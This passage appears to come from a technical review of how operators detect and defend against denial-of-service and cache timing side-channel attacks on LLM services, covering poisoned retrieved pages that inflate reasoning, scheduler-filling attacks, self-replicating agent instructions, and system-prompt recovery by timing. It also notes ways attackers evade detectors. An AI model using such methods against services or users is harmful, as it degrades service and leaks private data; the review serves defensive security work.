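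An operator can look for a poisoned page by grouping requests by the documents they retrieved. Suppose a company's assistant normally uses 400 reasoning tokens on a question, but uses 8,000 whenever its search results include a certain page. Grouping by document would show that the 8,000-token requests all retrieved that page, while grouping by user wouldn't reveal much because anyone might retrieve it. However, a page about a difficult subject could produce the same pattern.

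### Whether long answers slow other users

Miao and colleagues also ran the 7-billion-parameter model as a service, using vLLM on one NVIDIA A800 GPU, and sent it 20 requests a minute. When 10% of the requests were hostile, the time to first token (TTFT) rose to between two and three times normal, and throughput fell from about 80 tokens a second to under 60. Response times fluctuated visibly even when only 1% of requests were hostile.

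A standard result from queueing theory, Little's law, explains why so few requests can have this effect. If requests arrive at a rate $\lambda$ and each takes an average time $W$, the average number in progress is

$$N=\lambda W .$$

On GSM8K, a normal request took 4.7 seconds to answer and a hostile one took 105 seconds. At 20 requests a minute, about 1.6 normal requests would be in progress at a time. If one in ten requests were hostile, about 4.9 would be in progress, even though requests arrive no faster. A rise in running requests without a rise in arrivals is therefore a useful sign of this attack, though it can also mean that honest users have started asking harder questions.

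In a separate experiment on defences, also with 10% hostile traffic, other users' TTFT rose from 22 to 40 milliseconds, a delay nobody would notice. The number of running requests rose from 2.2 to 17.4, and KV cache use rose from 0.1% to 17.3%. Those two measurements would give an operator a much clearer warning than TTFT.

Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* that attacks on the model alone are largely ineffective against modern servers. They ran Qwen3-8B with vLLM on an NVIDIA L40S, with a batch size of 16, and used LoopLLM, an attack that makes the model repeat itself. Even when 50–75% of requests were hostile, the time to first token for normal users rose by only about 3–5.7%. The time per output token rose by 5 milliseconds, or roughly 7%.

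They attribute this to continuous batching, in which the server admits a waiting request as soon as any running request finishes. A long answer occupies one place in the batch, but the other places keep turning over. For one hostile request on a server with enough free capacity and memory, they derive the limit

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{TTFT}_{\text{attack}}]-\mathbb{E}[\text{TTFT}_{\text{normal}}]\le\frac{T_{\text{prefill}}}{B},$$

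where $T_{\text{prefill}}$ is the time needed to process the hostile input and $B$ is the batch size. If the input takes 160 milliseconds and the batch has 16 places, the average extra wait is at most 10 milliseconds. The length of the hostile answer doesn't appear in the formula.

The two experiments conflict less than their percentages suggest. If the fall from 80 to 60 tokens a second refers to the speed of a single answer, it adds about 4 milliseconds per token, close to the 5 milliseconds Wang and colleagues measured. TTFT on Miao and colleagues' lightly loaded server started so low that an extra 18 milliseconds nearly doubled it.

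Attacks on the model alone still slow servers that batch requests, but only modestly while the servers have spare memory. They can still be expensive, because someone has to pay for the extra tokens. Gu and colleagues say more generally that a large increase in a model's work does not always cause the system to fail. The outcome depends partly on how much spare capacity the system has and whether users share the resource under attack.

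### Filling the server's memory

The protection from batching ends when the KV cache is full. Even before that, a fuller cache slows every user a little, because the GPU has to read the stored results for all the running requests at each decode step. Wang and colleagues approximate the time for a step as

$$T\approx\frac{aF}{R}+b,$$

where $F$ is the number of tokens in the cache, $a$ is the memory each one takes, $R$ is the speed at which the GPU reads its memory and $b$ covers the rest of the work. If each token takes 0.15 megabytes and the GPU reads a terabyte a second, 100,000 tokens in the cache add 15 milliseconds to every step.

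Wang and colleagues designed an attack called Fill and Squeeze to exploit the scheduler, the part of the serving engine that decides which requests run. The attacker first uses long answers to fill the cache. Many schedulers serve requests in order of arrival, so if the first request in the queue needs more memory than is free, all the requests behind it wait, including small ones that would fit.

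The attacker then adds just enough load to make the engine interrupt running requests. If the engine has to repeat their prefill, the time needed grows roughly with the square of the text's length, while the attacker pays for only a few more tokens.

The attack does much more damage than long answers alone. According to the paper's abstract, time to first token (TTFT) rose to up to 75–742 times its normal value, while the introduction gives an average slowdown of 20–280 times compared with existing attacks. Some users waited tens of seconds for a first token. The attack also cost 30–40% less than existing ones.

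An operator would easily notice that something was wrong, because the cache stays nearly full, the waiting queue grows while the number of running requests does not, and the count of interrupted requests climbs. It's harder to tell whether the cause is an attack, because a legitimate rush of long documents can have the same effects. An attacker can also mix long requests with short ones, and can estimate how full the cache is from the delays in the responses they receive.

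Operators can narrow the search by adding up each customer's cache use, in tokens multiplied by seconds, during the minutes before each interruption. An honest customer with long documents would sometimes have the highest total. A customer who repeatedly has the highest total just before interruptions, and sends little at other times, deserves a closer look. An attacker with many accounts could spread the load so that none stands out.

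### Making speculative decoding fail

Some attacks increase the computation needed for each token instead of adding tokens. *Speculative decoding* speeds up a large model by pairing it with a faster one. The faster model, called the drafter, proposes the next few tokens, and the large model checks them in a single pass. The large model keeps the proposals before the first one it rejects and adds one token of its own. When the two models usually agree, the large model needs far fewer passes.

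If the large model accepts each proposal with probability $r$, given that it has accepted the ones before, then with $k$ proposals the average number of tokens per pass is

$$1+r+r^2+\dots+r^k=\frac{1-r^{k+1}}{1-r}.$$

With five proposals and an acceptance rate of 80%, each pass yields about 3.7 tokens. At 40% it yields about 1.7, so the same answer needs more than twice as many passes.

Jones, Yuan and Maffeis (2026) showed in *Speedbumps* that an attacker can cause such a fall by adding a short text to a document that an application processes. They tested seven methods of speculative decoding on Vicuna, an older family of open models, with maths, coding and summarisation tasks. Their more widely applicable attack reduced the speed-up by 12.2% on coding, 18.0% on maths and 36.8% on summaries. In the worst case, the average number of tokens per pass fell from 5.68 to 1.77.

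The attacker can do little more than cancel the benefit of speculative decoding. In one test with random sampling, the attack cut the speed-up from 2.78 times to 0.96 times, slightly slower than running without the drafter. All the experiments ran one request at a time. On a server that batches requests, the drafter helps less to begin with, but checking drafted tokens that are then rejected could also slow other users' requests.

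A monitor based on token counts can miss this attack. The operator has to track tokens per pass, but that value also varies by task. For EAGLE-2, one of the seven methods, it was normally 5.28 on coding and 4.08 on summaries. If users switched from coding to summarising, the server's average would fall by 23%, more than the 18% fall the attack caused for EAGLE-2 on maths. The operator therefore needs a separate baseline for each task.

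A server-wide average also changes little when there are few attacks. If normal requests average 5.68 tokens per pass and 1% of output tokens come from requests averaging 1.77, the overall average falls only to about 5.56. Jones and colleagues suggest watching for a drop in the average but leave testing to future work, and they expect false positives to be a significant drawback of filters.

Their results suggest that an attacker who wants to avoid suspicion may have to accept a much smaller slowdown. The attack often changes the answer visibly, so they added a penalty for changing the model's behaviour. In most configurations, the strongest penalty recovered 70–93% of the lost accuracy but reduced the attack's effect by 66–95%. One attack on a separate drafter was an exception, reducing tokens per pass by 12–16% at every penalty level.

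### Chains of tool calls

In agent systems, a hostile input can multiply calls as well as tokens. The survey by Zhang and colleagues describes CORBA, an attack that spreads self-replicating instructions from agent to agent. Its trace looks much like that of an accidental runaway.

Detectors for accidental loops can also catch deliberate ones, but an attacker can try to avoid them by varying the steps. It also helps to check whether the expanding tasks have read the same document or message. If several started to expand soon after reading it, its contents are a more likely cause than the agents' own stopping rules.

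Developers can also search for weak points before release. *Autonomy Comes with Costs* presents AgentDoS, a tool that analyses how an agent acquires and releases resources, then uses a language model to write test requests that push the agent towards excessive resource use. AgentDoS finds flaws in the agent but doesn't identify attacks in progress.

### Filtering the input

The simplest detector examines a request before the model runs. Many of these attacks rely on strings of text that look like gibberish, so researchers measure *perplexity*, which indicates how surprising a text is to a language model. For $n$ tokens it is

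$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i\right),$$

where $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to token $i$.

This test can miss a short piece of gibberish in a long document. If ordinary tokens contribute 2 to the sum and strange ones contribute 10, putting twenty strange tokens in front of a 60-token question raises its perplexity from about 7 to 55. In a text of 2,000 tokens in total, they raise it only to 8. Measuring perplexity in short windows would expose them, but it would also flag serial numbers, unusual names and fragments of code.

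When Miao and colleagues filtered requests by perplexity, the number running at once fell from 17.4 to 11.0, still five times the normal 2.2. They didn't adapt the attack to evade the filter, but Jones and colleagues note that an attacker can do this by favouring fluent text when searching for an effective string. The experiment also doesn't show how the filter affects hard but legitimate questions, because the harmless traffic was deliberately light.

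### Checking the output

An operator can instead check what the model writes. Miao and colleagues tested a detector that flags an answer if more than half of its four-token sequences are repeats, or if it compresses to less than a tenth of its original size. The detector raised only ten flags in total and caught under 5% of attacks, because the doubts in the model's output were worded differently each time. They also used a small language model to classify whether finished reasoning was excessive. This second detector missed up to 65.6% of the attacks, since long reasoning on legitimate inputs looks much the same.

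In both tests, three flagged answers led to a ten-minute ban for the account. The number of running requests fell to 9.1 with the repetition detector and 6.2 with the judge. These results seem better than the detection rates would suggest, and I doubt the bans explain the repetition detector's result.

The repetition detector led to just three bans. The attacker had 20 accounts and the experiment lasted 50 minutes, so if the accounts were equally active, the bans removed about 3% of the attacker's time, which is too little to halve the load. In another setting, ending long answers early apparently raised the number of running requests to 26, which is odd when requests arrive at a steady rate. Random variation between runs may explain much of the difference between the defences.

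Both checks also flagged answers too late to prevent the heavy computation, after the model had produced 10,000 to 15,000 tokens on average.

A better approach is to predict how long an answer should be and raise an alarm while the model is still writing. If the lengths of answers to normal requests of a given kind follow an exponential distribution, as most output lengths in Alibaba's traffic did, an alarm at seven times the predicted average would flag about 0.09% of those answers. Three of the six average ratios in the Chatter Attack table are above seven. The other three attacks, on o3, QwQ-32b and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's terminal tasks, would mostly pass as somewhat long answers.

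This calculation optimistically assumes that the predictions are right on average for each kind of question. An attacker could also choose a question that calls for a long answer. If legitimate answers average 5,980 tokens, as in the terminal tasks, the alarm wouldn't go off until an answer reached about 42,000 tokens.

### Scoring customers by their resource use

PD3F combines a comparison of this kind with a record of each customer's past behaviour. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), several of whom later wrote the survey on resource threats, say it works in three stages.

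1. PD3F measures each request's running time, peak GPU memory and utilisation, and input and output length. It reduces these to two scores, one for how much the request consumed and one for how closely its pattern resembles that of normal requests.
2. It uses the scores to raise or lower a customer's reputation. Customers with good reputations go first when the server chooses which requests to run.
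3. It gives each customer a soft limit on answer length. Once an answer passes that limit, PD3F raises the probability of the end token, especially if the text is repetitive.

The consumption score compares running time $T$, peak utilisation $G$ and output length $L$ with their averages for harmless requests:

$$I_c=\frac{\sqrt{T^2+G^2+L^2}}{\sqrt{\bar T^2+\bar G^2+\bar L^2}}.$$

As written, the formula adds quantities in different units without rescaling them, so the largest number dominates. Suppose a normal request takes 10 seconds, reaches 100% utilisation and produces 500 tokens, while a hostile one takes 200 seconds, reaches the same utilisation and produces 16,000 tokens. The score is 31.4, almost the same as the ratio of the two output lengths, 32. For long answers, this part of PD3F in effect compares the actual length with the usual length.

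It sets the normal range for each score from the quartiles $Q_1$ and $Q_3$ of past harmless requests. The upper limit is

$$Q_3+\lambda(Q_3-Q_1),$$

and the lower one mirrors it. If both scores fall outside their limits, the customer loses reputation in proportion to $I_c$. If only one does, the penalty is mild.

The soft limit on output rises with reputation. For a customer with reputation $S$, who started with $S_0$, it is

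$$L_{\text{limit}}=L_{\min}+\frac{S}{S_0}(L_{\max}-L_{\min}),$$

where $L_{\min}$ is normally twice the average answer and $L_{\max}$ is the system's maximum. With an average of 500 tokens and a maximum of 16,384, a customer who has lost half their reputation is limited to about 8,700 tokens. A new customer, with $S=S_0$, gets the full 16,384.

An attacker can exploit this starting value by repeatedly opening new accounts and using each one until its reputation falls. PD3F can't score a request until it has the answer's final length and running time, so the first hostile answer from each account can run to the maximum. When the hostile text is in a retrieved document, as with OverThink, PD3F penalizes the victim.

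Zhang and colleagues tested PD3F on six open models with three existing attacks. GCG-DoS uses optimised strings of text, AutoDoS uses more natural language, and P-DoS comes from poisoned training data. The researchers compared PD3F with eight other defences, and it was the only one that worked against all three attacks on every model. Perplexity filtering, for example, worked against GCG-DoS and P-DoS but failed against AutoDoS.

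The PD3F paper reports that the system at least halved the impact of the attacks and increased honest users' access to the service by up to 500%. The 500% figure is relative to a server under attack, where honest users had been getting very little access. It is good evidence that the scheduling works under attack, but it doesn't measure how often the system detects attacks correctly.

Zhang and colleagues took their harmless requests from five standard test sets, including GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions. But they tested general models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, which don't normally produce thousands of tokens of reasoning. The results may not carry over to a service where answers to harmless requests are often that long.

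Miao and colleagues later tried PD3F on a reasoning model. The defense cut the Chatter Attack's average output on GSM8K from 13,346 to 6,698 tokens, still about 16 times the normal length. Telling the model to reason in brief drafts instead cut it to 5,088. The researchers had not tuned their attack to defeat PD3F, so an attacker who did might force longer outputs.

*SHIELD* (2026), a newer defence, uses several cooperating agents to detect sponge attacks and rewrites its own instructions to try to adapt when one gets through. The paper reports that it detects both familiar and unseen attacks, but an opponent who studies SHIELD and changes tactics in response would be a harder test than an unseen attack.

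### How little of this research measures detection

The two surveys suggest that these gaps are typical. Gu and colleagues list the results that papers in the field report: slowdowns, extra operations, energy, token counts, frames per second, and consequences such as collisions. The list doesn't include detection rates or false positive rates, and even the measures it does include often can't be compared between papers.

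Zhang and colleagues add in their survey that many proposed remedies aim to make models more efficient, not to stop an attacker. Training a model to reason more briefly may lower everyone's costs, but it doesn't help an operator identify hostile requests. They also find that most attack research assumes full access to the model's weights, so less is known about attacks on commercial services.

Gu and colleagues favour limiting the work that enters each resource-intensive stage over trying to recognise every attack, although such limits also disadvantage honest users. Their preference is understandable because the evidence on detection is weak.

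Better evidence would require much larger sets of honest questions with long answers. Miao and colleagues drew 100 questions from most of their test sets, which is enough to show that an attack lengthens answers. But a detector that raised no false alarms on 100 honest questions could still have a false positive rate of almost 3%, at the 95% confidence level. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, a researcher would need about 3,000 honest questions without a false alarm.

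## Detecting timing attacks on shared AI services

Each request in a timing attack looks ordinary and uses few resources, so an operator has to detect the attack from how the requests relate to one another. Detectors for older attacks on processor caches read hardware performance counters. In a shared AI service, the serving software maintains the cache, so the gateway's records are more useful than those counters.

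### Why a cached opening answers faster

When the opening of a request is already in the KV cache, the server loads the stored results instead of computing them again. Song, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *The Early Bird Catches the Leak*, estimated the difference for a model with 7 billion parameters on an NVIDIA A100. Each new token takes about 14 billion operations, and the chip can do 312 trillion a second, so the time per token is

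$$\frac{2\times 7\times 10^{9}}{312\times 10^{12}}\text{ s}\approx 0.045\text{ ms}.$$

Loading the stored results for one token takes about 0.35 microseconds, less than a hundredth of that.

The saving adds up over a long text. *Governing the KV Cache* (Addagada, 2026) measured it with a model of similar size on an A100 running vLLM. With a shared opening of 2,119 tokens, the time to first token (TTFT) was 149.6 milliseconds when the server computed everything and 32.8 milliseconds when the opening was cached. The saving was 0.055 milliseconds per token, close to the theoretical estimate.

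Suppose a clinic's assistant starts every request with the same instructions, followed by a patient's name. An attacker who knows the instructions can send them with a name added. If another user has recently asked about that patient, more of the text is in the cache and the answer starts sooner. If the cache can match text one token at a time, the attacker can also recover unknown text by guessing each token in turn and keeping the guess that gets a faster answer.

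### How well the attacks work

Caching one token changes the response time by less than half a millisecond, even on a model with 70 billion parameters, so random variation in the server's speed can hide the difference. Song and colleagues tested their attack over a local network, against Llama models served by the open-source engine SGLang. With one measurement per guess, they recognised 88% of cached tokens and wrongly identified 10% of uncached ones as cached. Taking ten measurements per guess improved these rates to 99% and 0.3%.

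The complete attack recovered tokens with a success rate of 89%. It needed an average of 5.6 guesses and 111 requests per token, or about 20 requests per guess. Half of these appear to be comparison requests that use a deliberately wrong token to cancel out the effect of changes in the server's load.

From 200 confidential system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model), the attack recovered an average of 11.6 tokens each from the 100 on which it did best. The 89% is therefore not the share of each hidden text recovered. The attack was limited to 80 guesses per token, and the software that proposed the guesses often failed to find the right one within that limit. The longest recovery was 81 tokens and took 10,260 requests. The attacker also had to clear the cache between measurements by sending unrelated text, and the request counts seem to exclude that traffic.

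PromptPeek, an attack presented at a security conference in 2025, uses the order of the replies. According to Song and colleagues, it relies on a scheduling rule in SGLang that gives priority to requests whose openings match the most cached text. An attacker can therefore submit several guesses together and tell which one matches best by which the server answers first. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) lists success rates of 99% for a user's input, 98% for the template around it and 95% for a whole prompt. The attack needed 148 to 306 requests per token. It wouldn't work on a server that handles requests strictly in order of arrival.

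Recognising a long document takes far fewer requests, because the time difference is much larger. Song and colleagues built an application that summarised documents with DeepSeek's commercial service and tried to find out which of 200 known documents another user had submitted. Each document had about 12,000 to 24,000 tokens. With one request per document, the attack was right 89% of the time, with a false positive rate of 5%. A law firm's competitor could use such a test to learn which merger the firm is working on, even though the documents are public.

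Some services also keep a *semantic cache*, which stores answers and returns them to anyone who asks a sufficiently similar question. A stored answer arrives in milliseconds, while a new one can take seconds. Song and colleagues used this difference to try to detect whether a user had asked about a particular person with a particular medical condition. They detected 81% of such questions with one request and 95% with five, but with five requests they also wrongly flagged 15% of questions about the same person with a different condition.

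### Listeners leave no trace

All these attackers have to send requests to the service, so the gateway has a record of what they did. Someone who can observe a user's network connection, such as an internet provider or the operator of a public Wi-Fi network, can record the sizes and timing of the encrypted packets that carry an answer without sending any requests. This doesn't change the work the service does, so no detector that uses the service's telemetry can find the observer.

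In *Whisper Leak* (November 2025), Microsoft researchers trained classifiers to distinguish encrypted conversations about one sensitive topic, the legality of money laundering, from unrelated questions. For many of the AI services tested, the classifiers scored above 98% on a measure that combines precision and recall, where 100% is perfect. The researchers also simulated a listener monitoring 10,000 ordinary conversations for every one on the target topic. For many models, they projected that the listener would catch 5–50% of the target conversations with no false alarms.

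The projection of perfect precision is uncertain because the test used only about 11,700 unrelated questions. Even a classifier that raised no false alarms on them could have a false positive rate as high as 0.026% at the 95% confidence level, or 2.6 false alarms per 10,000 unrelated conversations. If it caught half of the target conversations, as few as 16% of its alarms might be correct. A listener looking for rare conversations faces the same problem as an operator looking for rare attacks. But a government that wants a list of suspects might find 16% precision useful.

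OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI had introduced protections by the time the researchers published. OpenAI, for example, adds random text of varying length to each piece of a streamed answer, which disguises the length of the tokens. This padding doesn't change the gaps between packets, so a listener can still use them. Sending several tokens together would hide more of the timing but make the answer appear less smoothly.

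Speculative decoding, in which a large model checks tokens proposed by a faster one, also leaks information through timing. When the faster model guesses well, several tokens arrive almost at once, so predictable text arrives in larger bursts than unusual text. Carlini and Nasr showed in *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference* (2024) that an eavesdropper could use these differences to identify a conversation's topic, such as medical advice or coding, with over 90% precision on open-source systems. An operator can check for this leak by recording its own encrypted traffic and testing whether a classifier can tell topics apart, but this test can't detect whether anyone is listening.

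### Why a prober has to branch

Mirage, the defence by Yan and Zhang, uses the fact that a prober has to try many continuations of the same opening. They express this as a lower bound. Let $H$ be the attacker's uncertainty about the secret, in bits, and $C$ the most information that one request can reveal. To recover the secret almost without error, the attacker needs at least

$$k \ge \frac{H}{C}$$

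requests. In plain terms, someone who learns only a little from each request needs many requests to learn a lot.

An eight-digit account number has 100 million possible values, or 26.6 bits of uncertainty. If each request gives a yes or no answer, it reveals at most one bit, so the attacker needs at least 27 requests. A real attack needs more, because most guesses are wrong and a wrong guess rules out little. If each digit is a separate token and the attacker can test the digits one at a time, each digit takes 5.5 guesses on average, for a total of 44. An attacker who can test only complete account numbers needs about 50 million guesses on average.

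The bound is weaker when a delay also shows how much of a request matched the cache. Yan and Zhang note that one request could then reveal up to $\log_2 L$ bits for a text of $L$ tokens. This is about 10 bits for 1,000 tokens, which lowers the bound for the account number to three requests. The number of requests that real attacks need is therefore better evidence for this kind of detection than the bound.

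### How Mirage counts and delays

Mirage keeps a score for each user and each sensitive opening. When a request arrives, the software computes a hash of everything after the opening and checks whether it has seen that continuation before. With a weight of $\omega$ for the sensitivity of the opening, the new score is

$$S_{\text{new}} = \gamma^{\Delta t} S_{\text{old}} + \omega\,\phi,$$

where $\Delta t$ is the time since the last request in seconds, and $\phi$ is 1 for a new continuation and 0 for a repeat. By default $\omega$ is 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.995, so the score loses about half its value every 138 seconds. A cap keeps an attacker from pushing the score so high that the opening stays locked for hours.

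Mirage delays the answer if the score is above a threshold, which is 1 by default. The table shows an attacker who makes three guesses in ten seconds, waits ten minutes and tries again. It also includes a threshold of 1.5 for comparison.

| Time | Request | Score | Threshold 1 | Threshold 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | First guess | 1.00 | Normal speed | Normal speed |
| 5 s | Second guess | 1.98 | Delayed | Delayed |
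| 10 s | Third guess | 2.93 | Delayed | Delayed |
| 610 s | Fourth guess | 1.14 | Delayed | Normal speed |

By Yan and Zhang's formula, the default allows only one undelayed guess in total, not one each time the score has decayed, as they describe it. A new continuation adds 1, and the remainder of the old score never reaches zero, so the total exceeds the threshold however long the attacker waits. In practice, a computer's rounding would erase the remainder after about two hours. An honest doctor who asks a second question about the same patient would also get a delayed answer. With a threshold of 1.5, the doctor could ask a new question at full speed after 138 seconds, but an attacker who waits that long could also make another guess.

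For a delayed answer, Mirage makes the cached text look uncached. The gateway estimates how long an uncached request of the same length would take under the current load, choosing a time that about 97% of such requests would beat and adding a safety margin. If the first token is ready at time $t$ and the target is $\tau$, the gateway holds back every token by

$$\Delta = \max(0,\ \tau - t).$$

If a cached answer is ready after 150 milliseconds and the target is 418, for example, Mirage delays the whole stream by 268 milliseconds. If it delayed only the first token, the tokens produced in the meantime would arrive in a burst, and the attacker could tell that the answer was cached. The GPU can do other work during the delay. Mirage also shuffles the order of replies to simultaneous guesses, which stops attacks like PromptPeek that depend on the order.

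### What Mirage achieved

Yan and Zhang tested Mirage on SGLang with 500 invented medical consultations, each containing a name and a condition. They handled one request at a time to make the attacker's measurements as clear as possible. They limited EarlyBird, the attack by Song and colleagues, to recovering one token from 467 candidates. InputSnatch recovers a name and a condition from a known template, and OptiLeak uses the order of replies. The table gives the attacks' success rates without a defence and with Mirage.

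| Model size | EarlyBird | InputSnatch | OptiLeak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters | 92.4% → 0.2% | 59.4% → 0.4% | 68.8% → 0.0% |
| 8 billion | 33.4% → 0.0% | 34.2% → 0.4% | 81.8% → 0.0% |
| 1.8 billion | 6.2% → 0.0% | 0.0% → 0.0% | 67.6% → 0.0% |

Attacks that measure delays work better on larger models, since each uncached token takes longer to process. The largest model in the test is small by commercial standards, so an unprotected commercial service could be more exposed than the models tested, though it would also have more background noise.

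Mirage adds little overhead when nobody is probing. On public text, which it doesn't meter, the median time to first token was 55.2 milliseconds with the defence and 54.4 without. Each decision took about 6.4 microseconds, and tracking 10,000 sensitive openings used about 35 MiB of ordinary memory.

The researchers also tested Mirage against an attacker who knows exactly how it works, takes 20 measurements of each guess and trains a classifier to separate cached from uncached text. The researchers report the results as AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random cached case above a random uncached one, where 0.5 is no better than chance. On the smallest model, Mirage reduced the AUC from 0.96 to 0.53. When the classifier could also use the gaps between tokens, the AUC was 0.53–0.58 on the 8-billion-parameter model and up to 0.63 on the largest model.

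The small leaks that remain matter because an attacker can combine weak evidence from many requests. Yan and Zhang convert an AUC of 0.53 into a leak of at most 0.06 bits per request, so recovering the account number would take at least 440 requests. By the same conversion, an AUC of 0.63 gives at most 0.26 bits per request and a minimum of about 100 requests. These figures are rough because the formula calls for a classifier's accuracy instead of its AUC. Even so, an operator shouldn't assume that a user who keeps probing after Mirage starts the delays is harmless. The score could also trigger an alert or a limit on further requests.

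An attacker can instead guess slowly enough for the score to return to zero before each guess. In a test of this approach where the victim's text stayed cached throughout, the attack succeeded 76.5% of the time. Yan and Zhang consider the test conditions unrealistic because a busy server would discard the victim's text during the long waits, but how long text stays cached depends on the service. Chu and colleagues list cache lifetimes of about five minutes for Anthropic, an hour by default for Google and hours to days for DeepSeek. A confidential system prompt can stay cached even longer because every user of the application, including the attacker, causes the server to store it again.

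With a threshold of 1.5, an attacker would have to wait about 219 seconds between undelayed guesses. At that rate, the 44 guesses for the account number would take under three hours if one measurement per guess were enough. An operator who chooses a higher threshold to help honest users therefore also needs a slower decay or a daily limit on new continuations.

### Popular openings and attackers with many accounts

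Honest users can also create many continuations of one opening, such as when thousands of people use the same assistant or several doctors ask different questions about one patient. Mirage exempts openings that the operator has marked as public. For sensitive openings, it normally keeps a separate score for each logged-in user, so the doctors' questions don't count toward a single score.

Yan and Zhang also found that when all users shared one score, Mirage delayed 93% of honest requests that continued a popular sensitive opening, raising the time to first token from 25 to 87 milliseconds. With a separate score for each user, it delayed none, but this result comes from a simulation. Under the default formula, the result can hold only if each user asks just one new question about the opening or waits hours between questions.

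Mirage scores each logged-in account separately and doesn't delay an account's first guess, so an attacker with 44 accounts could make the 44 guesses for the account number without a delay. Changing internet addresses doesn't help an anonymous attacker, because all anonymous traffic shares one score. The researchers report no test against an attacker with many logged-in accounts.

An operator could add a second counter for each opening across all accounts. This counter would need a higher threshold because honest users also add to it. It could give extra weight to new accounts, which an attacker is more likely to use. One account that tries many continuations is enough evidence to justify a delay, while a surge across many accounts may only justify checking when those accounts were created and how similar their requests are.

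Mirage can tolerate many false alarms because each one only delays a user briefly. In the earlier example of ten attacks in a million sessions, a precision of 1% made the alarms useless to staff who had to investigate them. Nobody needs to investigate if the only consequence is that 1,000 honest users wait an extra 60 milliseconds, but the same detector would be unacceptable if it suspended accounts.

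### Secrets that take one request to confirm

Counting continuations works poorly when the attacker already has a good guess. Addagada gives the example of a banking assistant that builds its requests from a template, such as "Show transactions for account" followed by a number and a month. Some servers match text only in blocks of 16 tokens, which makes free text practically impossible to recover. But an attacker who knows the template can fill in a whole block with one account number and learn from a single request whether anyone has recently asked about that account.

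The lower bound still holds here. The attacker wants one bit of information, which one request can supply. Mirage would let that request through because it allows a first guess. It would catch someone who uses one account to try a list of account numbers, since each number is a new continuation of the same template.

Mirage can also delay every request with a sensitive opening, including the first. That closes the gap, but in Yan and Zhang's test it raised the median time to first token for an honest user's first request from 150 to 417 milliseconds. The choice depends on whether it would be harmful for an outsider to learn that a particular name or document has come up at all, as it usually would be for a hospital or a law firm.

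Mirage doesn't protect against network listeners who infer topics from the gaps between tokens, because it deliberately leaves those gaps unchanged. It also doesn't cover leaks through token counts, hardware or direct access to the cache.

### Removing the leak

An operator doesn't have to detect probing if one user's requests can never match another's cached text. The simplest way to ensure this is to give each tenant a separate cache. In vLLM, an operator can do this by adding a *salt*, a value specific to the tenant, to the calculation that identifies cached text. Identical text then gets a different identifier for each tenant, so neither tenant's requests can match the other's entries.

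If each tenant has a separate cache, the server has to compute shared text again for every tenant. The extra work depends on how much text users have in common. In three collections of requests that Chu and colleagues examined, between 9% and 63% of the text could be reused across users. Separate caches increased the time to first token by 2–9% on a 13-billion-parameter model and by 8–39% on a 70-billion-parameter model. In Yan and Zhang's tests, a server close to its capacity took about 1.9 seconds to begin an answer with separate caches, compared with 0.6 seconds with Mirage and 0.5 with no defence.

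Separate caches also protect only the tenants that the provider can tell apart. In the document summariser test, the victim and the attacker used the same application, which had one key, so DeepSeek would have counted them as one customer. To separate its users, the application's developer has to pass on an identifier for each one or run separate accounts.

SafeKV, the system by Chu and colleagues, keeps each new piece of cached text private and shares it with other users only if it seems harmless after checking. It first uses fixed rules to find patterns such as email addresses and phone numbers, then a small language model to find less obvious personal information. If the small model's result is uncertain, the main model checks the text in its context. The checks run in the background, so a slow check postpones sharing but doesn't delay an answer.

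SafeKV recovers much of the speed lost by using separate caches. In multi-turn conversations on DeepSeek-R1, separate caches raised the time to first token (TTFT) by 118% compared with full sharing, while SafeKV raised it by 34%. SafeKV also processed 1.4 to 2.7 times as many tokens per second as separate caches across the workloads tested.

SafeKV's privacy protection depends on its classifier. SafeKV prevented the attacker from distinguishing cached from uncached text in over 94% of the periods tested, which leaves some sensitive text exposed. The small model was about 97% accurate on ordinary examples of personal information but only about 50% on long, complex ones, where the system has to rely on the main model. A classifier for personal information may also miss other secrets, such as the name of a company in a planned merger.

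SafeKV therefore monitors shared text for signs of probing. For each piece of text, it computes

$$\text{RDR}=\frac{\text{number of different users}}{\text{number of cache hits}}.$$

Chu and colleagues write in their description of the design that the alarm fires when the ratio of accounts to hits becomes unusually high for text that previously had one user, but in their security analysis they write that it fires when the ratio stays low. The low-ratio rule would catch one account that probes a victim's text and gets 100 hits (a ratio of 0.01), while the high-ratio rule would catch 100 accounts that get one hit each (a ratio of 1). An operator who copies the design would need both rules, though an honest user who keeps returning to one document could trigger the low-ratio rule.

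Addagada proposes applying the salt only from the point where the private text begins, which would keep more of the speed gained from caching. With 2,000 shared tokens followed by 119 private ones, it would keep an estimated 93% of that gain, and with 1,500 shared tokens, 63%. Addagada extrapolated both figures from the TTFT measurements above and did not test this form of salting. An operator would have to identify correctly where the private text begins. Attackers could also still probe the shared text, so it must not contain a confidential system prompt of the kind that Song and colleagues recovered.

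| Defence | Main cost | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Separate cache per tenant | Recomputing text that tenants share | Probe users who share the same key |
| SafeKV | Running classifiers, and some recomputation | Probe text that the classifiers wrongly approved |
| Salt from the private part onward | Deciding where private text begins | Probe the shared opening |
| Mirage | Delaying users who try many continuations | Make a free first guess from each account |

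Salting doesn't work for semantic caches, because they match meaning instead of exact text. The operator of a semantic cache has to keep separate stores of answers or remove private details before searching for a match. Song and colleagues replaced names, email addresses and similar details with placeholders, which added about 4% to the response time. This doesn't hide a sensitive topic when the request contains no such details.

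Other changes leave the leak open but make an attacker easier to detect. When Song and colleagues simulated a cache that matched text only in blocks of four tokens instead of one, the share of tokens recovered fell from 91.5% to 49%. The number of requests per recovered token, including failed attempts, rose from 215 to 471, which would more than double the trace an attacker leaves for each token.

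### Auditing providers from outside

Customers usually can't inspect a provider's cache, but they can test it with their own text. In August 2024, Song and colleagues repeatedly sent identical requests to 11 commercial services and compared the first response time with the later ones. They found signs of caching in seven, including services from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. The difference in response time was typically several hundred milliseconds. The researchers also set the models to vary their wording and checked that the answers differed, which ruled out a semantic cache that returned a stored answer.

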